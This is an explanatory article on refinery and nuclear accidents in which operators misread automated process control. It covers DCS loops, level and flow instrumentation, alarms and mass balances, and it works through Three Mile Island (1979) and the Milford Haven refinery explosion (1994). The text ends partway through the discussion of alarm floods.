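# Refinery and chemical plant accidents in which operators misread an automated process

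## How an automated plant is run and what its operators can see

Oil refineries and chemical plants run around the clock, and for most of that time computers make the adjustments. A distributed control system (DCS) reads the plant's instruments, moves its valves, and shows readings and alarms on screens. A few people supervise the plant. The board operator runs a process unit from the screens in a control room, while outside operators work at the equipment, where they turn hand valves, drain vessels and read local gauges. In several major accidents at refineries and chemical plants, and in one at a nuclear power station, the people supervising the plant misunderstood what was happening in it for minutes or hours.

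A board operator does not see the plant directly and learns about a vessel from sensor signals or by radio from a colleague standing next to it. McMillan's *Essentials of Modern Measurements* lists flow, pressure, temperature, level and pH as the most common measurements in the process industry. The operator has to work out from a few dozen such numbers what the liquids and gases are doing, often in several places at once. At a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one board operator normally covered five process units and a flare, according to *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

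### One column and its control loops

Refineries rely heavily on distillation columns, tall steel vessels that separate liquid mixtures by boiling point. Feed enters partway up the column. Heat at the base boils some of the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays, becoming richer in light, low-boiling material. It leaves at the top, condenses in a cooler and collects in a drum. Pumps return part of that liquid to the column and send the rest away as product. The heavy material runs down to the base and leaves through a pipe at the bottom. The base should always hold enough liquid to keep the bottom pump from running dry, but the level should stay well below the trays.

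A control loop looks after that level. It consists of a measurement (the level in the base), a target called the set point, and a valve on the bottom pipe that the DCS moves to bring the measurement to the target. Most such loops use some version of this rule, where L is the level reading and S the set point, both in per cent:

valve opening = u₀ + K × [(L − S) + (1/T) × ∫(L − S) dt]

Here u₀ is the valve's starting position, K sets how strongly the loop reacts to an error, and T sets how fast it acts on an error that persists. In automatic mode, with a set point of 50, a reading of 60 and K equal to 2, the valve opens by 20 percentage points at once, then keeps opening slowly for as long as the reading stays above 50. In manual mode, the operator enters the valve opening directly, and the valve stays there even if the level changes.

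Automatic mode can hide problems from an operator. Suppose the bottom pipe starts to clog. The loop opens the valve further, the level stays at its target of 50, and the only sign of trouble is that the valve is unusually wide open. The loop responds to the instrument's reading, which may differ from the true level. If the instrument reads 30 when the true level is 70, the loop will close the valve and fill the column while the screen shows the level returning to target.

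The loop above is conventional. It follows a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, and it corrects one measurement by moving one valve. Model-based advanced control uses a mathematical model of the interactions among many variables to calculate coordinated moves in advance, and usually sends them to conventional loops as new set points. A learned controller follows a rule that software fitted to data or found by trial in a simulator, for example by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). HSE, the British safety regulator, advises plants to treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and to assess the risks accordingly. Its guidance dates from when parts of the main international standard on electronic safety systems were still drafts.

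### Command, position and flow

When the DCS sets the bottom valve to 40 per cent, 40 is the commanded position. The valve's actual position may differ, and a sensor on the valve stem can measure it if one is installed. Measuring how much liquid passes through the valve requires a flow meter in the pipe.

The command sent to a valve, the valve's position and the flow through the pipe normally agree, so it is easy to mistake one for another. They differ when something breaks or someone has changed the piping arrangement. If the valve loses its air supply, it does not respond when the command changes. If the plug inside has come off its stem, the stem moves to 40 per cent and the position sensor confirms it, but the loose plug blocks the pipe. If an outside operator has shut a hand valve further along, the control valve really is 40 per cent open but nothing flows. Operators could detect all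 three problems with a working flow meter, but only the lost air supply with a position sensor.

The *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control rooms, make the same distinction between "demand" and actual status. Under the guidelines, displays should identify which of the two they present and avoid any change that could mean more than one plant state. A valve symbol driven by the command alone, for example, looks the same whether the valve has closed or has jammed open after receiving the command to close. Control-room software can show command and position separately. In the graphics documentation of AVEVA, a software maker, a bar on the valve symbol represents the output to the valve and a separate triangle marks the measured position. The triangle appears only "if available", so for many valves operators may see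 only the command.

HSE advises measuring reactor cooling and stirring as directly as possible. It prefers to measure cooling water flow rather than rely on a signal that the pump has stopped, and to measure a stirrer's torque rather than its shaft speed, because the shaft can keep turning after the blades have come off.

### How a level reading comes about

Of the common measurements, level is the one where the gap between signal and fact is hardest to see from a control room. A level transmitter is an instrument that infers the height of liquid in a vessel, over a limited span, from pressure, buoyancy or radar. A common type connects to the vessel at two points, one above the other, and measures the difference in pressure between them. As DwyerOmega's *level measurement applications* sets out, that difference equals the height of the liquid multiplied by its specific gravity. In metric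 units:

Δp = ρ × g × h, so h = Δp / (ρ × g)

where ρ is the density of the liquid and g the acceleration of gravity. The instrument measures Δp only. An engineer supplies ρ when setting it up, and if the liquid later becomes hotter or changes composition, the calculated height is off. ABB's *A dozen ways to measure fluid level* gives the same warning for displacers, which are weights hung in the liquid that seem lighter as the liquid rises around them.

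An invented example shows how bad this can get. The two connections on the column base are 2 metres apart, with 0 per cent at the lower one and 100 per cent at the upper, and the engineer assumed a liquid density of 800 kilograms per cubic metre. The liquid is now hot, and its density is only 640. When the true level is at the upper connection, the transmitter reads 640/800, or 80 per cent. If the liquid rises another 5 metres, it adds the same pressure at both connections, so the reading stays at 80 per cent. If the liquid then warms until its density is 600, the reading drops to 75 per cent, although the column is fuller than before. A high-level alarm set at 85 per cent would never sound. A displacer fails in the same way once the liquid covers it, because from then on only density affects the force on it.

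Guided wave radar, which times a pulse travelling down a probe, avoids the density problem because, as CSB notes, it is independent of most liquid properties. One drum at Toledo had both a radar instrument and a differential pressure instrument. But radar also has a limited span and cannot measure a level above the top of its probe.

### Alarms, trips and relief valves

Engineers assume that control loops will sometimes fail, so they add further protection. IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, teaches this approach as defence in depth, meaning many layers of different kinds. On the column, the first layer is ordinary control. If it fails to control the liquid level, an alarm prompts the board operator to act. If the operator does not act, or acts wrongly, a safety instrumented system takes over. Its sensors, logic and valves are separate from ordinary control and bring the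 plant to a safe state automatically. It might shut off the feed when the base is too full, which engineers call a trip. The last layer is the relief and flare system. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve opens and releases the contents into pipes that lead to a knock-out drum, which removes liquid, and then to a stack, where the gas burns.

The American standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". exida's *Alarm Management* explains that this excludes notice of a pump stopping normally and messages meant for a maintenance technician. Because each alarm requires a response, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can respond to them, which the industry calls an alarm flood.

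HSE gives failure rates for some of the layers. A designer may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. HSE says an operator answering an alarm in a well-designed system typically fails one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the control system fails once every eleven years, the operator fails one time in ten, and a trip fails one time in a hundred (an assumed figure), multiplying the rates gives a seemingly comforting result of one overfilled column in about 11,000 years.

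That calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the loop, the alarm and the trip all rely on one level transmitter whose reading is stuck at 80 per cent. The loop then acts on a false reading, the alarm stays silent and the trip never acts. The 11,000 years shrink to the time it takes that transmitter to fail. HSE therefore asks for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and recommends comparing the two systems' measurements of the same quantity to reveal any disagreement before the trip is needed. It also favours diverse technology, such as relief valves. A spring-loaded relief valve needs no transmitter, but it responds to pressure, and a column can fill with liquid for a long time before the pressure rises enough to open the valve.

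### Mental models and the mass balance

An operator's mental model is their working belief about what state the plant is in and how it will respond. An operator who correctly believes that a column is half full can still be wrong that opening the bottom valve will lower the level. The NRC likewise treats situation assessment as covering both the plant's present state and where it is heading, and recommends trend graphs to help operators predict the latter.

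No operator's mental model of a plant is complete, and most gaps do no harm. Here a model counts as wrong, whether or not the operator is to blame, when it differs from the plant's actual state or behaviour in a way that would change what the operator should do. The model is compared with the plant as investigators later reconstruct it, not with what the screens showed. An operator who correctly reads a false level and believes it therefore has a wrong model, though possibly a reasonable one. If the operator instead distrusts the reading and knows that the level is uncertain, the model is only incomplete.

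Operators do have one check that needs no level instrument at all. Matter does not vanish, so whatever flows into a vessel and does not flow out must still be inside. This is the mass balance:

dM/dt = F_in − F_out

The vessel's inventory, M, is the mass it holds. The inventory changes at a rate equal to the total mass flow in, F_in, minus the total mass flow out, F_out.

In the same invented column, feed enters at 100 tonnes an hour, while the top product leaves at 45 and the bottom product at 40, so the column gains 15 tonnes an hour. The level reading has stayed at 80 per cent for the last 40 minutes, during which the column has gained 10 tonnes. If each metre of the base holds 5 tonnes, the liquid has risen 2 metres. That is the transmitter's entire span, so a correct reading could not have stayed at 80 per cent.

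Flow meters have errors as well, so the size of the gap matters. If each meter could be wrong by 2 per cent of its reading, the worst combined error would be 3.7 tonnes an hour. That is far below 15, but it could explain a gap of 3. The balance also cannot identify the cause of the gap. The bottom flow meter might be reading far too low, or liquid might be escaping through an open, unmetered drain. To find out, someone has to check a level instrument that works on another principle, or send an outside operator to the sight glass, a window or tube on the vessel that shows the liquid directly.

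Adding up the flows is simple, but an operator has to think of doing it and needs the right flows on the screen in the same units. NRC's guidelines call for information in directly usable form so that users need not compute or convert it during a task. They also state that people may fail to investigate highly reliable automated systems because those systems rarely fail. An operator who sees a steady reading and no alarm has little reason to add up the flows.

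Accident investigators can do that calculation afterwards from recorded data and compare the result with what the operators believed at the time. Four such investigations come first, in date order from 1979 to 2022, followed by a discussion of what they have in common. Surveys of alarm loads in working plants and simulator tests of display designs come next, and then theory and experiments on why people lose track of automation. The evidence from plants under learned controllers comes last because its bearing on operators depends on all the rest.

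## Three Mile Island, 1979: a valve light that reported the command

The earliest of the four accidents happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Like a refinery's board operators, the people in the reactor's control room had to infer where the liquid was from pressures, temperatures, a level reading and the lights on a panel. For more than two hours, the system lost the water that cooled the fuel through an open relief valve, while the operators believed that the valve was shut and that the system held too much water.

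The accident wrecked the reactor, although nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. It led to unusually thorough inquiries. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reported later that year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a Special Inquiry Group under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, ranks it as the most important event in the first fifty years of US nuclear power regulation. The accident also influenced other industries, partly through the sociologist Charles Perrow, who drew on it for his theory of "normal accidents".

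### The pressurizer and its relief valve

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) supplied the reactor. Uranium fuel in the core heats water, and pumps circulate that water through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. The water that touches the fuel is far above its ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only because the system holds it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

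The pressurizer, a tank connected to the rest of the system by a pipe at its base, maintains that pressure. It holds water in its lower part and steam above. When the reactor water warms, it expands, pushing some water up into the pressurizer and compressing the steam. The rest of the system is normally full of liquid, so the water level in the pressurizer also indicates how much water the whole system holds. Operators used it that way because they had no instrument for the water level in the reactor itself.

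A relief valve on top of the tank opened on an electrical signal when the pressure rose too high. It discharged through a drain pipe into another tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

### From 4:00 to 6:22 a.m.

Just after 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The trouble probably started in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, where water had leaked into the air lines that work the valves. Within two seconds safety systems shut down the turbine. Less heat was leaving through the steam generators, so the reactor water warmed and expanded. When the pressure reached 2,255 psi, the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into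 the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, which water had to carry away.

So far the plant had responded normally. At 13 seconds the pressure was down to 2,205 psi, and the relief valve should have closed. The power that held it open went off, as the panel light indicated, but the valve stayed open.

Emergency pumps had meanwhile started, but a closed valve in each of the two lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators. Panel lights showed both valves closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but the problem occupied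 the crew while water was escaping elsewhere.

Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumps about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor system. The pressurizer level was already climbing. About two and a half minutes later the other control room operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one injection pump and cut the second pump's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began draining water through the let-down line, the ordinary outlet for surplus coolant. The President's Commission found that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

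About a minute after the cutback, the water in the reactor began to boil. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that was collecting the relief valve's discharge, and more water spilled onto the floor. Shortly after 5:00 the four pumps that circulated the reactor water began to vibrate badly, because they were moving steam as well as water. To protect them, the operators shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, as their training required, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

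In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and the let-down line. That averages about 320 gallons a minute, more than three times what the throttled injection pump was adding. A mass balance would have revealed the shortage, but the crew had no flow reading for the relief valve and no reason to include it, because they believed it was shut.

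By about 6:00, at least a few fuel rods had ruptured. Soon afterwards, managers of the utility, Metropolitan Edison, held a conference call with Leland Rogers, B&W's site representative. Rogers recalled asking whether the block valve was shut and being told, after someone checked, that it was. The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened.

It remains unclear why the crew closed the valve. Frederick testified on one occasion that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and on another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restarted full injection for almost an hour afterward, so they may have closed the right valve without understanding that the reactor was short of water. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water.

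### The valve light and the drain pipe

The light on the panel showed only the command sent to the valve. According to the President's Commission, the operators relied on the light and so did not heed other indications. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve gave them little help because it did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

The relief valve had stuck open at the same reactor a year earlier, and the plant added the light afterwards to address this problem. Someone had evidently seen that operators needed to know about this valve, but chose a light that showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

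The temperature of the drain pipe was the one measurement the crew had that depended on flow, because hot fluid from an open relief valve heats the pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But the relief valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered occasions just over 200°F.

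Zewe recalled readings of around 230°F on the morning of the accident, but recorded data show that they reached 285°F (141°C). He attributed the high temperature to leftover heat, since the valve had opened at the start and the pipe would need time to cool. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less so as time passed, because a pipe with nothing flowing through it should have been cooling. Metropolitan Edison had not told its operators what temperatures to expect after the valve had opened and closed normally, so they had little to compare the readings with.

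### How the level rose while water was escaping

The crew also made a mistake in interpreting an instrument that was working. It correctly showed that the pressurizer was filling, but the operators wrongly concluded that the rest of the system must be full.

That conclusion is sound in ordinary operation, when level and pressure rise and fall together. Warming water pushes up into the pressurizer and squeezes the steam, which raises both. A leak below the pressurizer drains water from the tank and lets the steam expand, which lowers both. But a leak at the top of the pressurizer lets out the steam, so the pressure holding the water down drops. Once it has dropped far enough, the hot water in the reactor boils. The new steam takes up much more room than the water it came from and pushes the remaining liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer.

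A volume balance shows the effect:

W = M/ρ − (V − S)

W is the volume of liquid in the pressurizer, M the mass of liquid in the whole system and ρ its density. V is the volume of the reactor, pipes and steam generator tubes, and S is the volume of steam inside them. While S is zero and ρ is constant, W falls when M falls. When steam forms, S can grow faster than M/ρ shrinks, and W then rises.

In an example with invented figures, a system holds 300 cubic metres of water in the reactor and pipes and 20 in the pressurizer. It loses 30 cubic metres through the relief valve, and steam fills 40 cubic metres of the reactor and pipes. That leaves 260 cubic metres of liquid in the reactor and pipes and 30 in the pressurizer. The pressurizer level has risen by half even though the system has lost nearly a tenth of its water.

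At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer first rose for ordinary reasons. After 48 seconds the pumps were adding more water than the relief valve was losing, and soon afterwards the water warmed and expanded because the steam generators had run dry. Boiling in the reactor began to drive the level up only after about five and a half minutes. The operators could not have told from the level reading alone that the cause had changed.

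The operators could have inferred a leak from the pressure, which kept falling, and the temperature, which held steady, even while the injection pumps were running. The panel displayed both readings, which together determine whether water boils. But as the President's Commission pointed out, it gave no direct indication that the combination meant the cooling water was turning to steam. An operator had to think of checking for boiling and then compare the two readings.

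### What the operators had learned

The crew's training discouraged that question. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition called "going solid". Without a steam cushion, the pressure becomes hard to control and can damage the system. Frederick later explained that the fast-rising level had suggested that too much water was being injected and the system was about to go solid.

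The simulator reinforced the rule. Devanney's *A Little Background*, citing the Kemeny and Rogovin reports, describes a simulator that always moved pressurizer level and pressure in the same direction and stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill. An operator could practise on it for years without meeting the combination that appeared on 28 March. B&W also failed candidates who broke its injection rules in the certification exam, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at another plant with a B&W reactor. The Three Mile Island operators knew in general terms that water boils when the pressure falls low enough, but nobody had specifically trained them in the danger of boiling in the core.

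The operators' beliefs about the valve and the water level also reinforced each other. Because they thought the relief valve was shut, they saw no obvious leak and took the high level to mean that the system had too much water. Believing that, they saw no need to look for a leak.

### Other signs of a leak

The water in the containment sump was a strong clue. At about 4:20 a.m., Frederick took a call from the auxiliary building, where an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump. The control room computer gave the same figure. Frederick did not know where the water was coming from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the source of the water unexplained.

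Temperature and pressure inside the containment building were also rising, and the operators switched on cooling equipment and fans. Neutron instruments gave higher readings than normal, another sign of steam in the core, but the crew did not recognise it. When the coolant pumps shook, the operators thought about damage to the pumps. They responded to each symptom without questioning their belief that the relief valve was closed.

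People who arrived later also failed to identify the problem at first. George Kunder, the reactor's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. and saw that the pressurizer level was off the top of its scale while the pressure was low. He had never seen the two behave that way, but the block valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived.

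### More than 100 alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave the crew no useful information. The printer that logged the alarms jammed at one point and fell more than an hour and a half behind, so an operator who checked it at 5:45 would have been reading about events from before 4:15.

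The panel was hard to read even in normal operation. A shift supervisor testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a new light appeared among dozens that operators were used to seeing, much as they had become used to the drain pipe's high temperature. The President's Commission found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous but never resolved the problem. One of the reactor's operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had changed nothing.

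*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), written for the NRC's Special Inquiry Group, examined the first 150 minutes of the accident. The team built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what they had done. An operator at the 5th percentile for height, standing at the front panels, could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels on controls and displays. The alarms were not colour-coded or ranked by priority. These findings establish that the room was badly designed, but they cannot show how much each fault mattered that morning, since most of the displays counted had nothing to do with the relief valve.

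### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Another crew had already faced almost the same situation. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a B&W reactor, lost feedwater. Its relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, and the pressurizer level rose. The crew, with Derivan as shift supervisor, turned off high pressure injection. All five licensed operators involved took part in the decision or went along with it.

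After about twenty minutes Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew closed the block valve. The plant suffered no serious consequences. It had been running at only 9 per cent power, so its fuel produced much less decay heat than the fuel at Three Mile Island. The quick diagnosis also mattered, because twenty minutes into the Three Mile Island accident the coolant pumps were still circulating water through the core, and closing the block valve then would probably have prevented the damage.

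Several people saw the danger. On 1 November 1977, a B&W engineer named Kelly wrote in a memo that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to pressure. Kelly suggested guidelines and asked colleagues for their thoughts. A colleague named Walters replied nine days later that the operators had acted correctly given their training. Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan notes that neither memo explained that boiling in the reactor had pushed the level up. Without that explanation, the incident looked like a minor question of when to switch off a pump.

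Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior B&W engineer warned more forcefully that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC official raised the possibility of such an error in January 1978, but the NRC did not notify utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent the work to B&W, which took nine months to reply and never told its customers of the concern. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at B&W plants, and B&W had not told its customers about those failures either.

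Davis-Besse's official report on the incident also obscured the lesson. NRC regional staff objected that it did not describe turning off injection as an error. According to Derivan, the report's main author had been in the control room and believed the action was right because of having had the same training. Even a report that reached Three Mile Island would have been slow to reach the operators. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports of experience at other plants, circulation could take months, and the training department held only one two-hour class on the subject each year.

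### Operator error and the Commission's reply

Other investigations concluded that equipment failures had started the accident but that its fundamental cause was operator error. They reasoned that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed, but denied that this explained the accident. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the incident serious, then traced that action to poor training, confusing procedures, a control room unsuited to emergencies, and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. Given those deficiencies, the Commission was convinced that such an accident "was eventually inevitable".

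Malone and colleagues concluded that the human errors were not due to deficiencies in the operators. They found that the utility's training programme met government standards, but only 5 per cent of training time was spent on simulators, which they considered the best place to learn diagnosis. Their conclusion is a little too generous, because the crew had a written procedure that called for closing the block valve when the drain pipe was hot. However, the plant's management had let that rule lapse for weeks before the accident.

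The best evidence against blaming the individuals comes from Davis-Besse. By Derivan's count, about a dozen operators at the two plants, eighteen months apart, made the same initial mistake and thought they were acting correctly. Shared training could explain this in a way that one careless shift could not. The comparison is weaker evidence about the control room, since Derivan's crew also cut injection but then found the open valve in a seventh of the time taken at Three Mile Island.

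Derivan argues that the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries both avoided the root cause, which he identifies as B&W's simulator training and inadequate procedures. A contributing cause, he says, was that B&W did not understand how its own reactor would respond to a leak from the top of the pressurizer. The Walters memo supports him on this point. He also suggests that the investigators deliberately left out B&W's misunderstanding to stay clear of a coming lawsuit and of doubts about other reactors, but this is speculation. The President's Commission did write that the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions extended to the NRC, the utility and its suppliers, though it did not explain the physics as Derivan wanted. The utility's parent company sued B&W, and the two settled in 1983 before the court ruled on liability.

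## Milford Haven, 1994: a closed valve shown as open, and 275 alarms

On Sunday 24 July 1994, operators at a refinery near Milford Haven in Wales believed that a shut valve was open. For hours, the plant pumped flammable liquid into a column whose outlet was shut. The liquid escaped through the relief and flare system, broke a pipe and exploded at 13:23. Operators at Three Mile Island had made the opposite mistake fifteen years earlier, when they believed that an open valve was shut.

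The unit stood at Texaco's refinery and belonged to the Pembroke Cracking Company, which Texaco and Gulf owned jointly. HSE published a full investigation report in 1997 and later a summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, which attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously. Repairs cost about £48 million and the owners paid £200,000 in fines, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which keeps a database of industrial accidents set off by natural hazards, records that Britain lost about a tenth of its refining capacity for four and a half months.

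Luckily, the explosion happened on a Sunday, when few people work at a refinery, and this limited the injuries. It was also lucky that the neighbouring alkylation unit, which contained toxic hydrogen fluoride, withstood the blast.

### The path of the liquid

A fluidised catalytic cracking unit (FCCU) breaks heavy oil into lighter products over a hot catalyst. In the Milford Haven unit, streams of gas oil also carried heat from one part of the process to another. This saved energy, but it meant that a disturbance in one part soon reached the others.

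Three distillation columns stood in series downstream of the reactor. The first, the deethaniser, removed ethane and lighter gases. The remaining liquid flowed from its base to the debutaniser, which boiled off propane and butane and left naphtha, a liquid in the petrol range. The control valve that stuck was on the line carrying this naphtha from the base of the debutaniser to the naphtha splitter, which divided it into a lighter and a heavier product.

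The wet gas compressor pushed gas from the cracking process into the recovery section, where the three columns were. If the compressor stopped, the gas had to go to the flare. It passed through the unit's flare knock-out drum and left through a pipe 30 inches (75 centimetres) across, designed for gas only.

A DCS controlled the unit and raised most of its alarms. A separate critical process controller could shut down equipment automatically, but it covered only the reaction system, the wet gas compressor and the machinery that recovered power from hot gas. It did not cover the debutaniser or the flare drum.

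### From the storm to 13:23

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 a.m. A lightning strike cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and further dips followed, repeatedly stopping pumps and coolers. Pressure rose in the crude distillation unit, which supplied the rest of the refinery, until the safety valves released vapour. Lightning set the vapour alight. Staff shut down that unit and, during the morning, every Pembroke Cracking Company unit except the FCCU.

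The FCCU lost its feed and regained it between 7:47 and 8:00. While feed was short, the column levels fell. The control loops responded normally by closing the outlet valves to keep liquid in the vessels, first on the deethaniser and then on the debutaniser. When the feed came back, liquid flowed into the debutaniser again and the loop signalled its outlet valve to reopen, but the valve stayed shut. Two more power interruptions, at 8:27 and 8:29, added to the disturbance.

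From then on, the debutaniser had feed and heat but no outlet at its base. HSE explains that once the vessel was full, its contents could leave only through the pressure relief system. The debutaniser vented to the flare three times that day. Downstream, the naphtha splitter received no feed, and its level reading fell to zero and stayed there for about four hours.

The disturbance then spread to the wet gas compressor, which tripped more than once. Liquid can wreck a compressor, so drums upstream and between its stages collect it, and a high level in one of them shuts the machine down. The Joint Research Centre attributes the shutdown to the disturbed feed and to valve problems that nobody had recognised. Each trip protected the compressor but sent its gas to the flare, adding to the load on the knock-out drum.

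The crew had to remove the liquid that had collected before they could restart the compressor. They improvised a drain with a steam hose, which moved liquid towards the flare system. But the liquid had collected because the normal route out of the debutaniser was shut, and draining it did not open that route.

At 12:56 the flare drum's high-level alarm went off. There is no sign that anyone saw it. The drum kept filling for 27 minutes while the crew worked on the compressor. Liquid then entered the outlet pipe, which was already thin from corrosion. A moving fluid pushes on a bend in proportion to its density, and this liquid was hundreds of times denser than the gas the pipe normally carried. The pipe broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. About 30 seconds later the cloud reached a heater about 110 metres away and exploded.

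The blast disabled the flare system. With no safe way to dispose of what remained in the unit, firefighters cooled the surrounding vessels and let the fires burn until Tuesday evening. The control room was damaged inside because its door had been left open after power cuts knocked out the air conditioning controls.

### How a shut valve looked open

The DCS was correctly commanding the debutaniser's outlet valve to open fully. In automatic mode, a control loop with a set point of 50 and a reading stuck at 79 keeps increasing its output to the valve until it reaches the maximum of 100 per cent. The valve then appears to the operator to be wide open.

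At Three Mile Island the panel showed only the command sent to the valve, and a flow measurement would have exposed the error. At Milford Haven the operators had a flow reading, but it matched the command, so checking it would have seemed to confirm that the valve was open.

A flow meter can show flow in a blocked pipe for a simple reason. Many flow meters narrow the pipe slightly and measure the resulting drop in pressure, Δp. The flow, F, is proportional to its square root:

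F = k × √Δp

where k is a constant for the meter. Suppose the pressure sensor has drifted and gives 1 per cent of its full range when nothing is moving. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the screen shows 10 per cent of full flow. An error of 4 per cent becomes a flow of 20 per cent. Whether the meter at Milford Haven failed in this way or another, the crew had two indications of an open valve and no independent third one to set against them.

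The debutaniser level reading did not help the operators either, because it stopped at 79 per cent and stayed there. A reading can hold steady like this when the vessel is flooded, as in the invented column earlier, or when the transmitter is faulty. To an operator, a vessel at 79 per cent looks rather full but under control, especially when its outlet seems to be fully open.

The belief that the valve was open was therefore reasonable at first, but the grounds for it weakened as the hours passed, as they had for the explanation of the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island. A wide-open valve should drain a vessel. The level could hold steady only if the inflow exactly matched the outflow, which might happen for a few minutes but was very unlikely to last for hours while feed, power and pressure were all changing.

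### The balance across the valve

The strongest evidence against the open valve was on its other side. The same stream that left the debutaniser should have entered the naphtha splitter, so the two vessels can be set out together:

debutaniser: dM₁/dt = F_in − F_top − F_valve

splitter: dM₂/dt = F_valve − F_light − F_heavy

M₁ and M₂ are the amounts in the two vessels. F_in is the feed to the debutaniser, and F_top is the flow of propane and butane leaving its top. F_valve is the flow through the valve, and F_light and F_heavy are the flows of the splitter's two products.

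The splitter's level reading was zero and not changing, so dM₂/dt was zero. The second equation then becomes F_valve = F_light + F_heavy, so product had to be leaving the splitter at the same rate as naphtha came in through the valve. If little or no product was leaving, the valve could not be open, whatever the command and the flow meter indicated.

Some invented figures illustrate the size of the discrepancy. If the indicated flow was 50 cubic metres an hour, 200 cubic metres should have passed through the valve in the four hours that the splitter read zero. That much liquid would stand 40 metres deep in a column with a cross-section of 5 square metres. A 5 per cent error in the flow meter could account for 10 of those cubic metres. The other 190 had not reached the splitter, so they were still in the debutaniser or had left by the only other routes, which led up to the top of the column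 and the relief valves.

This check would not have relied on the 79 per cent reading. From it, the crew would also have known to send someone to look at the valve, cut the feed, or both. But an operator would have seen the contradiction only by comparing the flow out of one vessel with the level in the next. A balance on the debutaniser alone would have counted the false flow as an outflow and might have looked nearly correct.

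An operator could still have explained it away, plausibly at this plant, by deciding that the splitter's level instrument was broken. When investigators tested 39 of the instrument loops after the accident, they found that 24 needed attention. The tests covered instruments whose behaviour had come under suspicion, so the figure is not a failure rate for the whole refinery. Even so, a crew used to faulty instruments can easily blame the instrument for any reading that does not fit. Checking the product flows from the splitter would have settled the matter, because a broken level gauge does not stop naphtha from leaving.

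### 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the system presented two operators with 275 alarms, about one every 2.3 seconds. The common threshold for an alarm flood is 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and this was roughly 26 times that rate.

If each alarm took an operator 30 seconds to recognise, acknowledge and deal with, two operators working without a pause could have handled about 43 of the 275 alarms in that time, leaving more than 230 unanswered. Thirty seconds per alarm is optimistic during an upset.

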